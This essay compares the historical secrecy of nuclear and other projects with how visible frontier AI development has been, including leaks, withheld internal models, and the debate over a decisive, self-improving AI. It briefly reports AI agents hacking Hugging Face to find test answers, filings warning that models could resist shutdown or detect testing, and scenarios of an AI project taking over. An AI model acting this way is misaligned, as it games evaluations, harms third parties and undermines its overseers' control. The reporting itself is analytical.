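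MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* reports the political scientist Vipin Narang's count that at least 29 countries have made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 tried to develop bombs, and ten succeeded. Six of the ten (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India) were big enough to go ahead on their own. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea had the support or tolerance of a powerful ally. Only South Africa hid its programme from hostile great powers until it had a weapon. Most other countries that tried to hide their programmes got caught, including Iraq, Libya and Syria.

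Discovery often came late. Israeli jets bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, when by Narang's account it was weeks from completion, although Syria would still have had to extract plutonium and build a weapon. International inspectors did worse than intelligence agencies. Inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that they repeatedly missed undeclared ones, especially before the 1990s. Even so, outsiders discovered all those programmes, or the governments abandoned them, before any of them produced a weapon. An average delay before discovery would mean little, because agencies often suspect a programme for years before they can prove anything.

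South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme only partly secret. According to MIT News, the world was largely surprised when the government announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. But SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the programme was not "a very big secret", because most analysts had assumed in the 1980s that it existed. A Soviet satellite had photographed an apparent test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977. In 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which was a strong hint that it had a weapons programme. Both accounts can be right if outsiders suspected the programme but knew few details, and Narang says that the United States had little concrete information.

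### Seeing bombs that were not there

False alarms matter as well as missed programmes, because an intelligence agency that suspected every country would never miss one. Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives results for 199 American intelligence judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would do so.

| Years | Said a country would seek the bomb | Of these, wrong | Said it would not | Of these, wrong |
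|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 |
| Total | 83 | 26 (31%) | 116 | 17 (15%) |

In the 1950s most of the alarms were false. Analysts wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each. Even when they treated their conclusions as certain, they were right only six times out of 14. By the 1960s they were right in 29 such cases out of 31. Miller thinks the agencies improved because they learned from their mistakes, such as their failure to spot Israel's programme in good time, which a government committee examined in January 1961.

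These figures measure forecasts of intentions, not the detection of hidden factories. The 199 judgements also cover the same countries repeatedly, including 20 each for Japan and West Germany, so they amount to far fewer than 199 independent tests.

British intelligence gave no warning of India's nuclear test in May 1974, although India's reactors were no secret. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German intelligence, describes a British assessment from 1969 that judged India unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years and promised ministers six months' warning of a test in the atmosphere. The assessment also said that India could quickly prepare a mere demonstration and conceal it, which is roughly what happened when India exploded the device underground. The British could not see India's decision to go ahead, but the comparison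 found that more information about intentions did not by itself make assessments more accurate.

Whether a secret holds also depends very much on who is trying to uncover it. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises the historian Vince Houghton's argument that US intelligence did well against the German bomb programme because General Groves controlled all the work, and badly against the Soviet one because several agencies shared it. However, Groves's own forecast was poor. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, he expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build a bomb, and President Truman thought it would never succeed.

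### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a group of a given size can keep a secret. He wanted to show that a faked Moon landing would have been exposed by now, but his formula applies to any secret. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) sets out the reasoning step by step.

1. Let $p$ be the chance that one insider gives the secret away in a given year. The chance that this person keeps quiet is $1-p$.
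2. If there are $N$ insiders and each acts independently, the chance that they all keep quiet for the year is $(1-p)^N$.
3. The chance of at least one leak that year is therefore $\varphi = 1-(1-p)^N$.
4. Grimes uses $\varphi$ as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that they follow the Poisson distribution, like the multiple discoveries earlier. The chance of no leak in $t$ years is then $e^{-t\varphi}$, and the chance of exposure is

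$$L = 1 - e^{-t\varphi}.$$

For the Manhattan Project, take 130,000 people, three years and a rate of four leaks per million person-years:

$$\varphi = 1-(1-0.000004)^{130{,}000} \approx 0.405, \qquad L = 1-e^{-3 \times 0.405} \approx 0.70.$$

That is a 70% chance of exposure.

Grimes got the rate of four per million by working backwards from three secrets that came out. The US National Security Agency, which had 30,000 staff, kept its PRISM programme for spying on internet users secret for about six years. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service, with 6,700 staff, left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin became the standard cure. Bad forensic science at the FBI, with 500 staff, came out after six years. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out within the time it lasted. The first two cases give about four leaks per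 million person-years, and the FBI case gives 245. He used the lowest figure so that his estimate would favour secrecy.

Within days a reader found a mistake. The published graphs showed that when the number of insiders shrank over time, so did the chance that the secret had already come out. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced $t\varphi$ with the integral of the changing yearly rate. The formula for a constant number of people stayed the same, so the correction does not affect the 70% figure.

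The correction left another problem in place. Since $\varphi$ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the formula cannot give more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even for a secret shared by everyone on Earth. It cannot reach 95% in less than three years. Grimes calculated that if 714,000 drug-company employees were hiding a cure for cancer, the chance of exposure would reach 95% after 3.17 years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same leak rate but counted in weeks, and the chance reached 95% in 45 weeks for about 887,000 drug-company employees. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit. A simple fix is to multiply people, years and leak rate, which for the Manhattan Project gives 1.56 expected leaks and a 79% chance of at least one.

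### What the formula leaves out

The difference between 70% and 79% is small compared with the uncertainty about the leak rate. All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out. He accepts that leaving out secrets that were kept could make the rate too high, but thinks his generous staff numbers more than make up for it. His figure of 30,000 people for the PRISM case is the entire staff of the agency, and Hagen objects that the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many people know a particular secret.

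The same objection applies to the 130,000 people of the Manhattan Project, most of whom did not know what they were making. If only 1,000 people knew enough to give the project away, the formula gives about a 1% chance of a leak instead of 70%. With the FBI's leak rate, it gives 48% for the same 1,000 people. The formula is not much use for prediction because defensible inputs can produce any of these numbers, but it does show why compartmentalisation is worthwhile.

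Insiders also differ, and they influence one another. *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* finds that most of the atomic spies acted out of ideology, and that a project in such a hurry could not be choosy about the talent it hired. A physicist at Los Alamos with communist sympathies was a far greater risk than a welder at Oak Ridge. The project's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, attributes its security mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, and Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, thought that what they had learned of was wrong. Fear matters too. For a constant staff of 60,000, the formula gives even odds of exposure after a little over three years, but the Soviet biological weapons programme went 16 years before its first senior defector. (It took time to grow to that size, which accounts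 for some of the gap.)

Grimes's weakest assumption is that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. The Manhattan Project had 1,500 leak investigations over 390,000 person-years, roughly a thousand times Grimes's rate, yet the American public and the German government did not find out what was going on. Hagen gives two counterexamples from Grimes's own cases. Mark Klein, a telephone technician, said publicly in 2006 that AT&T was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until Snowden produced documents in 2013. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals throughout the study.

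### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases from earlier chapters. A minus sign means that the outsiders knew before the first working version existed.

| Case | What was hidden | From whom | Time to disclosure | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | The project | Soviet leaders | about −4 years | 4 years |
| Atomic bomb | The project | American public | 3 weeks | 4 years |
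| Cocks's public-key method | The discovery | Public and academics | 24 years | 3 years 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | The technique | Academics | about 20 years | at least 14 years |
| Stealth aircraft | The programme | Soviet Union | about −2 years | 32 years |
| CORONA satellite | Spying from space | Soviet Union | 2 years or less | 20 months |
| Tabun | The nerve agent | Allies | over 8 years | over 8 years |
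| Soviet germ weapons | Scale of the programme | Western governments | 16 years from founding | unclear |
| V-2 rocket | The weapon | Britain | 2 months | unmatched during the war |
| British magnetron | The device | Germany | 3 years | none |
| Transistor | The invention | Public and rival firms | 6½ months | unclear |
| Wright aeroplane | Powered flight | Public | 1 day | 3 years 4 months |
| Obstetric forceps | The instrument | Other practitioners | about a century | about a century |
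| AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The proof | Public | 10 days | under a day |

The last two columns have surprisingly little to do with each other, as a comparison of stealth with Cocks's method makes plain.

The number of staff explains less than the formula would suggest. The Soviet germ weapons programme had tens of thousands of workers and stayed secret longer than many smaller projects. Small teams have an advantage, and Ross points out that arguments about leaks cannot rule out a small group that never needs to recruit anyone else. But secrecy also depends on how visible the testing is. A team of any size would have struggled to hide the V-2's test flights, while a cipher can be tested on paper. South Africa chose a simple uranium bomb that its designers could trust without a full-scale test, and it never carried out a confirmed one.

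Buildings and purchases reveal a project even if nobody talks. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect. The civilian programme buys from foreign firms that spies can infiltrate, its reactors and scientists are obvious targets for surveillance, and it usually brings inspectors. It also provides an excuse for owning suspicious equipment, but Miller finds that countries with nuclear energy have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. The Soviet germ weapons plants also had a civilian excuse for their equipment, but they had no inspectors. Large AI data centres are similarly hard to hide, though their purpose may not be obvious from outside.

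Secrets become harder to keep over time because more people have the chance to talk, retire or change their minds. But several of the longest secrets ended when the governments keeping them no longer saw much reason to do so. The British government chose to reveal Cocks's work, the American government declassified CORONA, and South Africa announced that it had built nuclear bombs.

Published science affects how long a developer's lead lasts more than how long the technology stays secret. Public-key cryptography and stealth both rested on published theory, but only stealth also required difficult manufacturing. This is probably the main reason its lead lasted about ten times as long as the lead from Cocks's public-key method.

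Secrecy also depends on whether outsiders recognise what they see, which is the easiest factor to overlook. Disbelief or inattention helped to protect tabun, the V-2 and the Wrights' aeroplane, and Narang says that nobody expected Syria to put a secret reactor above ground. Agencies can correct for this by becoming more suspicious, but their suspicion can be misplaced, as it was when American analysts suspected Belgium in the 1950s.

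### One man in an attic

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about as small as a secret project can be. The theorem, which Pierre de Fermat stated in about 1637, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ if $n$ is greater than 2. In 1986 Wiles, a British mathematician at Princeton, heard that Ken Ribet had shown the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a type of equation. Wiles gave up his other research and worked on the conjecture at home, mostly in his attic, for seven years.

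At first Wiles told only his wife. He published some already finished work a little at a time, so that colleagues would think he was busy with something else. He needed no laboratory, staff or special budget, so outsiders had almost nothing to notice. In January 1993 he told a colleague, Nick Katz, because he wanted somebody to check the argument. They disguised the checking as a graduate course with a dull title. The students did not know what the calculations were for and gradually stopped coming, until only Katz was left.

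Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge on 23 June 1993. Rumours had spread by then, and some people brought cameras. That summer Katz asked about a step that turned out to be wrong, and Wiles repaired the proof in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor. If the repaired proof counts as the first working version, the time to disclosure was about −15 months. Wiles had kept his attempt secret for seven years before the announcement, and if more people had read it, they might have found the gap sooner.

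Working in secret let Wiles concentrate, but it didn't stop others from trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. In March 1988 newspapers reported that Yoichi Miyaoka, a Japanese mathematician, had proved it by a different route. Other mathematicians soon found that Miyaoka's proof did not work. If it had, Miyaoka would have beaten Wiles even though Wiles's work had stayed secret.

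## How visible has the development of advanced AI been?

The main idea behind today's AI systems has been public since June 2017, when eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. It described the transformer, a neural network for translating text. Nearly all leading language models since then, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, are based on it.

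Companies have since become much less open about how they build their models, and by late 2026 they were keeping the strongest ones for themselves. Outsiders usually still find out within weeks or months that such a model exists, but they know less about how strong it is and often almost nothing about how the company made it.

### From open papers to withheld details

Most earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares every word with all the others at once. To interpret a word, it calculates a score $s_j$ for each word $j$ in the text and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

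$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", if "trophy" scores 2 as a match for "it", "suitcase" scores 1, and the other words hardly count, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The network therefore connects "it" mainly with the trophy. Chips can make all these comparisons at once, which makes it practical to train very large networks on very large amounts of text.

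"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, gave the number of layers, the training schedule and even the hardware (eight chips running for three and a half days). A year later OpenAI released the first GPT model, built on Google's design.

OpenAI gradually became less open. In February 2019 it described GPT-2 but withheld the full version for nine months, citing the risk of misuse. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and a breakdown of the training data. OpenAI did not release the parameters themselves, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 included many exam results but omitted the model's size, hardware, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to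 be so open before.

GPT-4 finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before its release, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck's post for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Some people used GPT-4 before the release without knowing it, because Microsoft put it into its Bing search engine in February 2023 and confirmed this only on the day of the launch. By that summer, unofficial reports put its size at about 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed.

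Competitors sometimes made the same discovery before any of them published it. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a rule for splitting computing power between making a model bigger and training it on more text. The best split used about 20 words or word fragments of text per parameter, far more than most developers were using. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this.

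### From Q\* to R1

On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that some of the company's researchers had warned the board about a discovery. The project was called Q\* and could reportedly solve some maths problems at primary-school level. After returning to his job, Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that it had some basis.

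Outsiders tried to work out the method from the name and from OpenAI's earlier papers. A popular guess was that Q\* searched through many lines of reasoning while a second model graded each step. The guess was sensible because OpenAI had published research on grading reasoning steps that May.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had a new name, Strawberry. On 12 September OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly because the full text would have helped competitors.

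The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with downloadable weights and a paper that explained the training, which relied on a surprisingly simple central procedure.

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer is known.
2. A program gives each solution a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each solution gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

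$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

4. Training makes the solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

If one of four solutions is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. This method doesn't require anyone to show the model how to reason. Using little more than this, DeepSeek raised an experimental version's score on a hard American school mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

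DeepSeek also reported that neither grading individual steps nor searching through lines of reasoning had worked well. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar method the same week that used neither technique. Anyone who spent 2024 acting on the popular guess about Q\* was probably working on the harder approach.

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that its web data might contain some of those answers. DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden it, but o1 had shown publicly that the general approach worked.

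OpenAI's lead over R1 was at least 14 months counting from Q\*, which existed by November 2023, but only four months counting from when o1, the model R1 matched, went on sale. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about training models to reason in this way, which would mean that it kept the method secret partly by accident.

### The Mythos leak

A draft announcement of an Anthropic model named Claude Mythos leaked on 26 March 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that the draft was among close to 3,000 unpublished files the company had left where anyone could find them. Many of the files were unused images and logos. The software behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files public unless somebody changed a setting.

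According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training Mythos, which was larger than its existing models and scored dramatically higher on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft also described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model" at hacking. Anthropic blamed human error, shut off access and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) compared two versions of the draft. One used the name Capybara instead, but whoever made the change had missed a subtitle that still said Mythos. Both drafts acknowledged that the model was very expensive to run. The same article mentioned a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, so outsiders knew of unreleased models at both companies. (An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained, and may be using,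 but has not offered to the public.)

Outsiders still had only Anthropic's word for how good Mythos was. Futurism pointed out that AI companies routinely promise great leaps, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed people the year before. Investors took the draft more seriously, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell the next day.

The official account came 12 days after the leak and largely matched the drafts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, describes a "striking leap" in scores. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The drafts proposed giving access first to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their defences, then slowly widening it. Anthropic did start with such organisations, but it decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general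 public.

Anthropic released a successor to the public that summer, with its hacking ability restricted. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that this public model, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, but its filters pass any cybersecurity task they detect to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5 performed slightly better than the model in the leaked drafts. Anyone who judged by the public model would have underestimated how well Anthropic's AI could hack.

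Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, 30 days before the leak and 42 days before the official announcement. The leak therefore revealed the model only 12 days early, and some customers already knew about it.

Restricting access did not work perfectly either. In April Anthropic investigated a report that a group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release, through a supplier's systems. Fortune (2026) quoted a security executive who thought a leak was nearly inevitable because the 40 or so approved companies probably gave thousands of people access. In late March Anthropic had also accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. That code could help a competitor copy the tool, but they would still need a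 model to run it.

### Models that stay inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic revealed two more unreleased models, which it called Model 1 and Model 2, in a 186-page report on the risks from its systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release Model 2, although the model appeared to be stronger than Mythos.

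It is hard to say how much stronger Model 2 was. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, or about a month of progress. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Zvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work without polishing its other skills. Even Anthropic has trouble measuring a model's strength, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy to be of much use, according to ai.rud.is.

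METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, then examined Anthropic much more closely. From 12 August to 29 October it studied the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* highlighted two further models, Models 3 and 4, which had finished training in August–September and September–October. Outsiders therefore learned of both within about three months of the end of their training.

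METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research.

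Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress was steady apart from one jump at Mythos. The internal models rule that out. A company can therefore hide a change in the trend, as well as its latest position on it, by withholding a few models.

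Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

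There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. It also criticised Anthropic, its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's later report on Claude Fable 5.1 still described that model's effect on the pace of research as "in line with current trends", which could be true if the trend was getting steeper.

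METR also acknowledged weaknesses in its estimate. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

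Anthropic had to disclose other information to sell shares. It filed its prospectus confidentially in June, but Reuters had seen it by September, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The 335-page public version followed in late October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that the models could resist being shut down and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate. Anthropic also told investors that models may detect when they are being tested, which limits how well it can assess their safety.

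The filing was more specific about money and plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. He says the core of the business plan is using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A competitor could learn a good deal about the scale and direction of Anthropic's work from these disclosures, but not how to train Model 4.

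By late November, more than two dozen sources, including people inside the companies, had told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

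Two dozen sources are a lot, but they were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. The models' public results are better evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. The proof shows that the model can produce work at this level, but not how often it fails or how much computing power it needed.

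In July OpenAI announced that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. The accident gave outsiders a glimpse of hidden work, as the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk had, but the Soviet government denied the cause of that release for years, whereas OpenAI disclosed the hack itself.

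### Existence, strength and method

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that using a model only inside a company produces no signals that outsiders can observe. A public release brings user complaints, independent tests, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. The events of 2026 show that this claim is a little too strong, since proofs, accidents and employees who talked all revealed something. But these signals are irregular, and most are better at revealing that a model exists than anything else about it.

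| Model | Outsiders knew it existed | They had a good idea of its strength | They knew how to make one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | June 2017 | June 2017 |
| GPT-4 | Rumours in 2022 | March 2023 | Never disclosed in full |
| o1 | November 2023, as Q\* | September 2024 | January 2025, from R1 |
| R1 | November 2024, from a preview | January 2025 | January 2025, apart from the data |
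| Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Model 2 | August 2026 | August 2026, in part | Not disclosed |
| Models 3 and 4 | November 2026 | Only very roughly | Not disclosed |

The dates in the table are for attentive outsiders. They also favor the companies in one respect, because most of the evidence on the strength of Anthropic's recent models came from Anthropic. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that there is no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use, although some new laws require summaries. They suggest publishing scores on a few public tests, the share of internal computing that goes to such models, and how long the models work without supervision. This information would not reveal a training method, but it could reveal strategy, for instance by alerting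 rivals to a large new model well before its release. The researchers would therefore give the more sensitive details only to regulators or trusted auditors.

### How far ahead, and how far behind?

There is no reliable average for the delay between internal use and public release. GPT-4 was released about seven months after pretraining ended, and o1 at least ten months after the first reports of it. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview after six weeks, but never released it to everyone. Model 2 may never be released publicly.

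Buck instead asked how far into the future an outside researcher would have to see to know as much as an employee of a leading AI company. Buck's guess was 2.5 months, close to the median view among the company staff consulted. This estimate measures useful information rather than the strength of models, and it applies to a researcher who already hears a lot of gossip, so a newspaper reader would be further behind.

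Buck wrote this after the announcement of Mythos Preview, when competition still seemed to be forcing companies to release models quickly. Buck also predicted that this could reverse if one company pulled ahead by using AI to speed up its own research, because it would then feel less pressure to release anything. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half also thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth thought companies would release them. One participant expected companies to keep their best model and sell cheaper ones trained on its output.

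There are better figures on how far developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the leading companies. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, up from about three in October 2025. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

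Epoch calculates this figure by finding the last date on which an open model would have matched the best closed model. If an open model released in June matches the best closed model from February, the lag is four months. The standard for a match is generous, because the open model only has to score higher in 5% of simulated comparisons that allow for uncertainty in the scores. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports that the lag would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's.

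The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model tested was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so these figures also roughly indicate how far China is behind. They could overstate the gap if Chinese companies have better unreleased models. They could also understate it, because developers often train open models partly on the output of closed ones, and Buck points out that this can make developers seem less far behind in technique than they are.

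All these estimates describe the past. *How far behind are open models?* explains that we can measure the age of the closed model that today's best open model has caught up with, but not yet how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, thinks the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company finds a new approach and narrowing as others work out what it did, as DeepSeek did with o1. If so, an average taken late in a cycle will make the next jump look less likely than it is.

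Epoch's comparison also needs public test scores, so it leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. If a company's best internal model were two months ahead of its best public one, an open model four months behind the public one would be six months behind the internal one. The same lag in months also means a larger gap in scores when progress is faster. At two points a month, a four-month lag is a gap of eight points. If everyone's rate of progress doubled and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points.

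## Could a decisive AI system be built today without outsiders knowing?

A decisive AI system would put its owner so far ahead that rivals could not catch up in time. Three kinds of developer might conceivably build one unnoticed. An unknown small group could not afford millions of chips, so it would need an idea that makes them unnecessary, and researchers disagree about whether such ideas exist. A secret state programme could afford the chips but would have to buy, house and power them, which leaves traces. A known company cannot hide that it trains AI models, but it could hide how good its best one is, and outsiders could not tell from satellite pictures of its data centres.

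### Is there a big idea left to find?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a blog in late 2008. They debated it again in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and an e-book followed in 2013. "Foom" refers to a sudden jump by an AI that improves its own design, then uses the better design to improve further. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting the jump to take weeks or hours and to leave one system far smarter than anything else. He pointed out that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build rockets. A few insights might make a similar difference in AI, and a small project could find them.

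In a post reprinted in the e-book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks an investor to fund a set of tools that improve one another. The company plans to sell very little and keep its main improvements to itself until it can break out and take over the world. Hanson thought the investor should be sceptical, because tools help to improve other tools all over the economy and such bursts of improvement usually run out. By his count, no more than three in all of history had noticeably changed the world's growth rate. He expected AI to need many improvements from many contributors, who would trade and copy them, so no project would get far ahead.

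Paul Christiano accepts that AI may greatly speed up its own development but expects plenty of warning. In 2018 he offered a testable prediction that the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. In a written discussion in September 2021 he argued that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that bigger rewards attract more people to do it. Several well-funded groups should therefore be selling weaker versions before anyone has a decisive one.

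The 2021 discussion centred on important facts that nobody has found yet, which even a perfectly efficient market cannot take into account. Christiano thought the Wright brothers had found a few such facts, but only because early aeroplanes were worth so little that hardly anyone else was trying. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that physics, rather than the bomb's value, determined how hard it was to build an atomic bomb. If one person could have worked it out quietly at home, as Wiles did with Fermat's Last Theorem, somebody would have done so, however valuable the bomb was.

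Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that history is still a reasonable place to start. If one in 20 comparable technologies had an immediate huge effect, he would start with a 5% chance that AI would too, and change that figure only for a specific reason. Entirely new physics would have been a good reason for the bomb. Shah saw nothing like it in AI, because he expected advanced AI to be much like existing neural networks, only larger. Bensinger thought the comparison itself was wrong, because general intelligence had already let one species take over the world and the history of steam engines and telescopes had little bearing on it. Their disagreement about secret projects therefore depended on whether general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do.

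### How the three views have fared

Events up to 2026 fit Christiano's view best. Every leading model had weaker public forerunners, and several companies are competing and have often matched one another within months. In 2021 Bensinger discussed the possibility that a neglected area of the field would produce general AI in 2026 and that GPT-3 would turn out to have been on a side branch. Instead, the strongest systems of 2026 descend from GPT-3. But competition has not made companies sell their best models, so the weaker forerunners Christiano expects may exist without the public ever using them. His economic test remains open, since world output is not yet growing fast enough to double in four years, let alone one.

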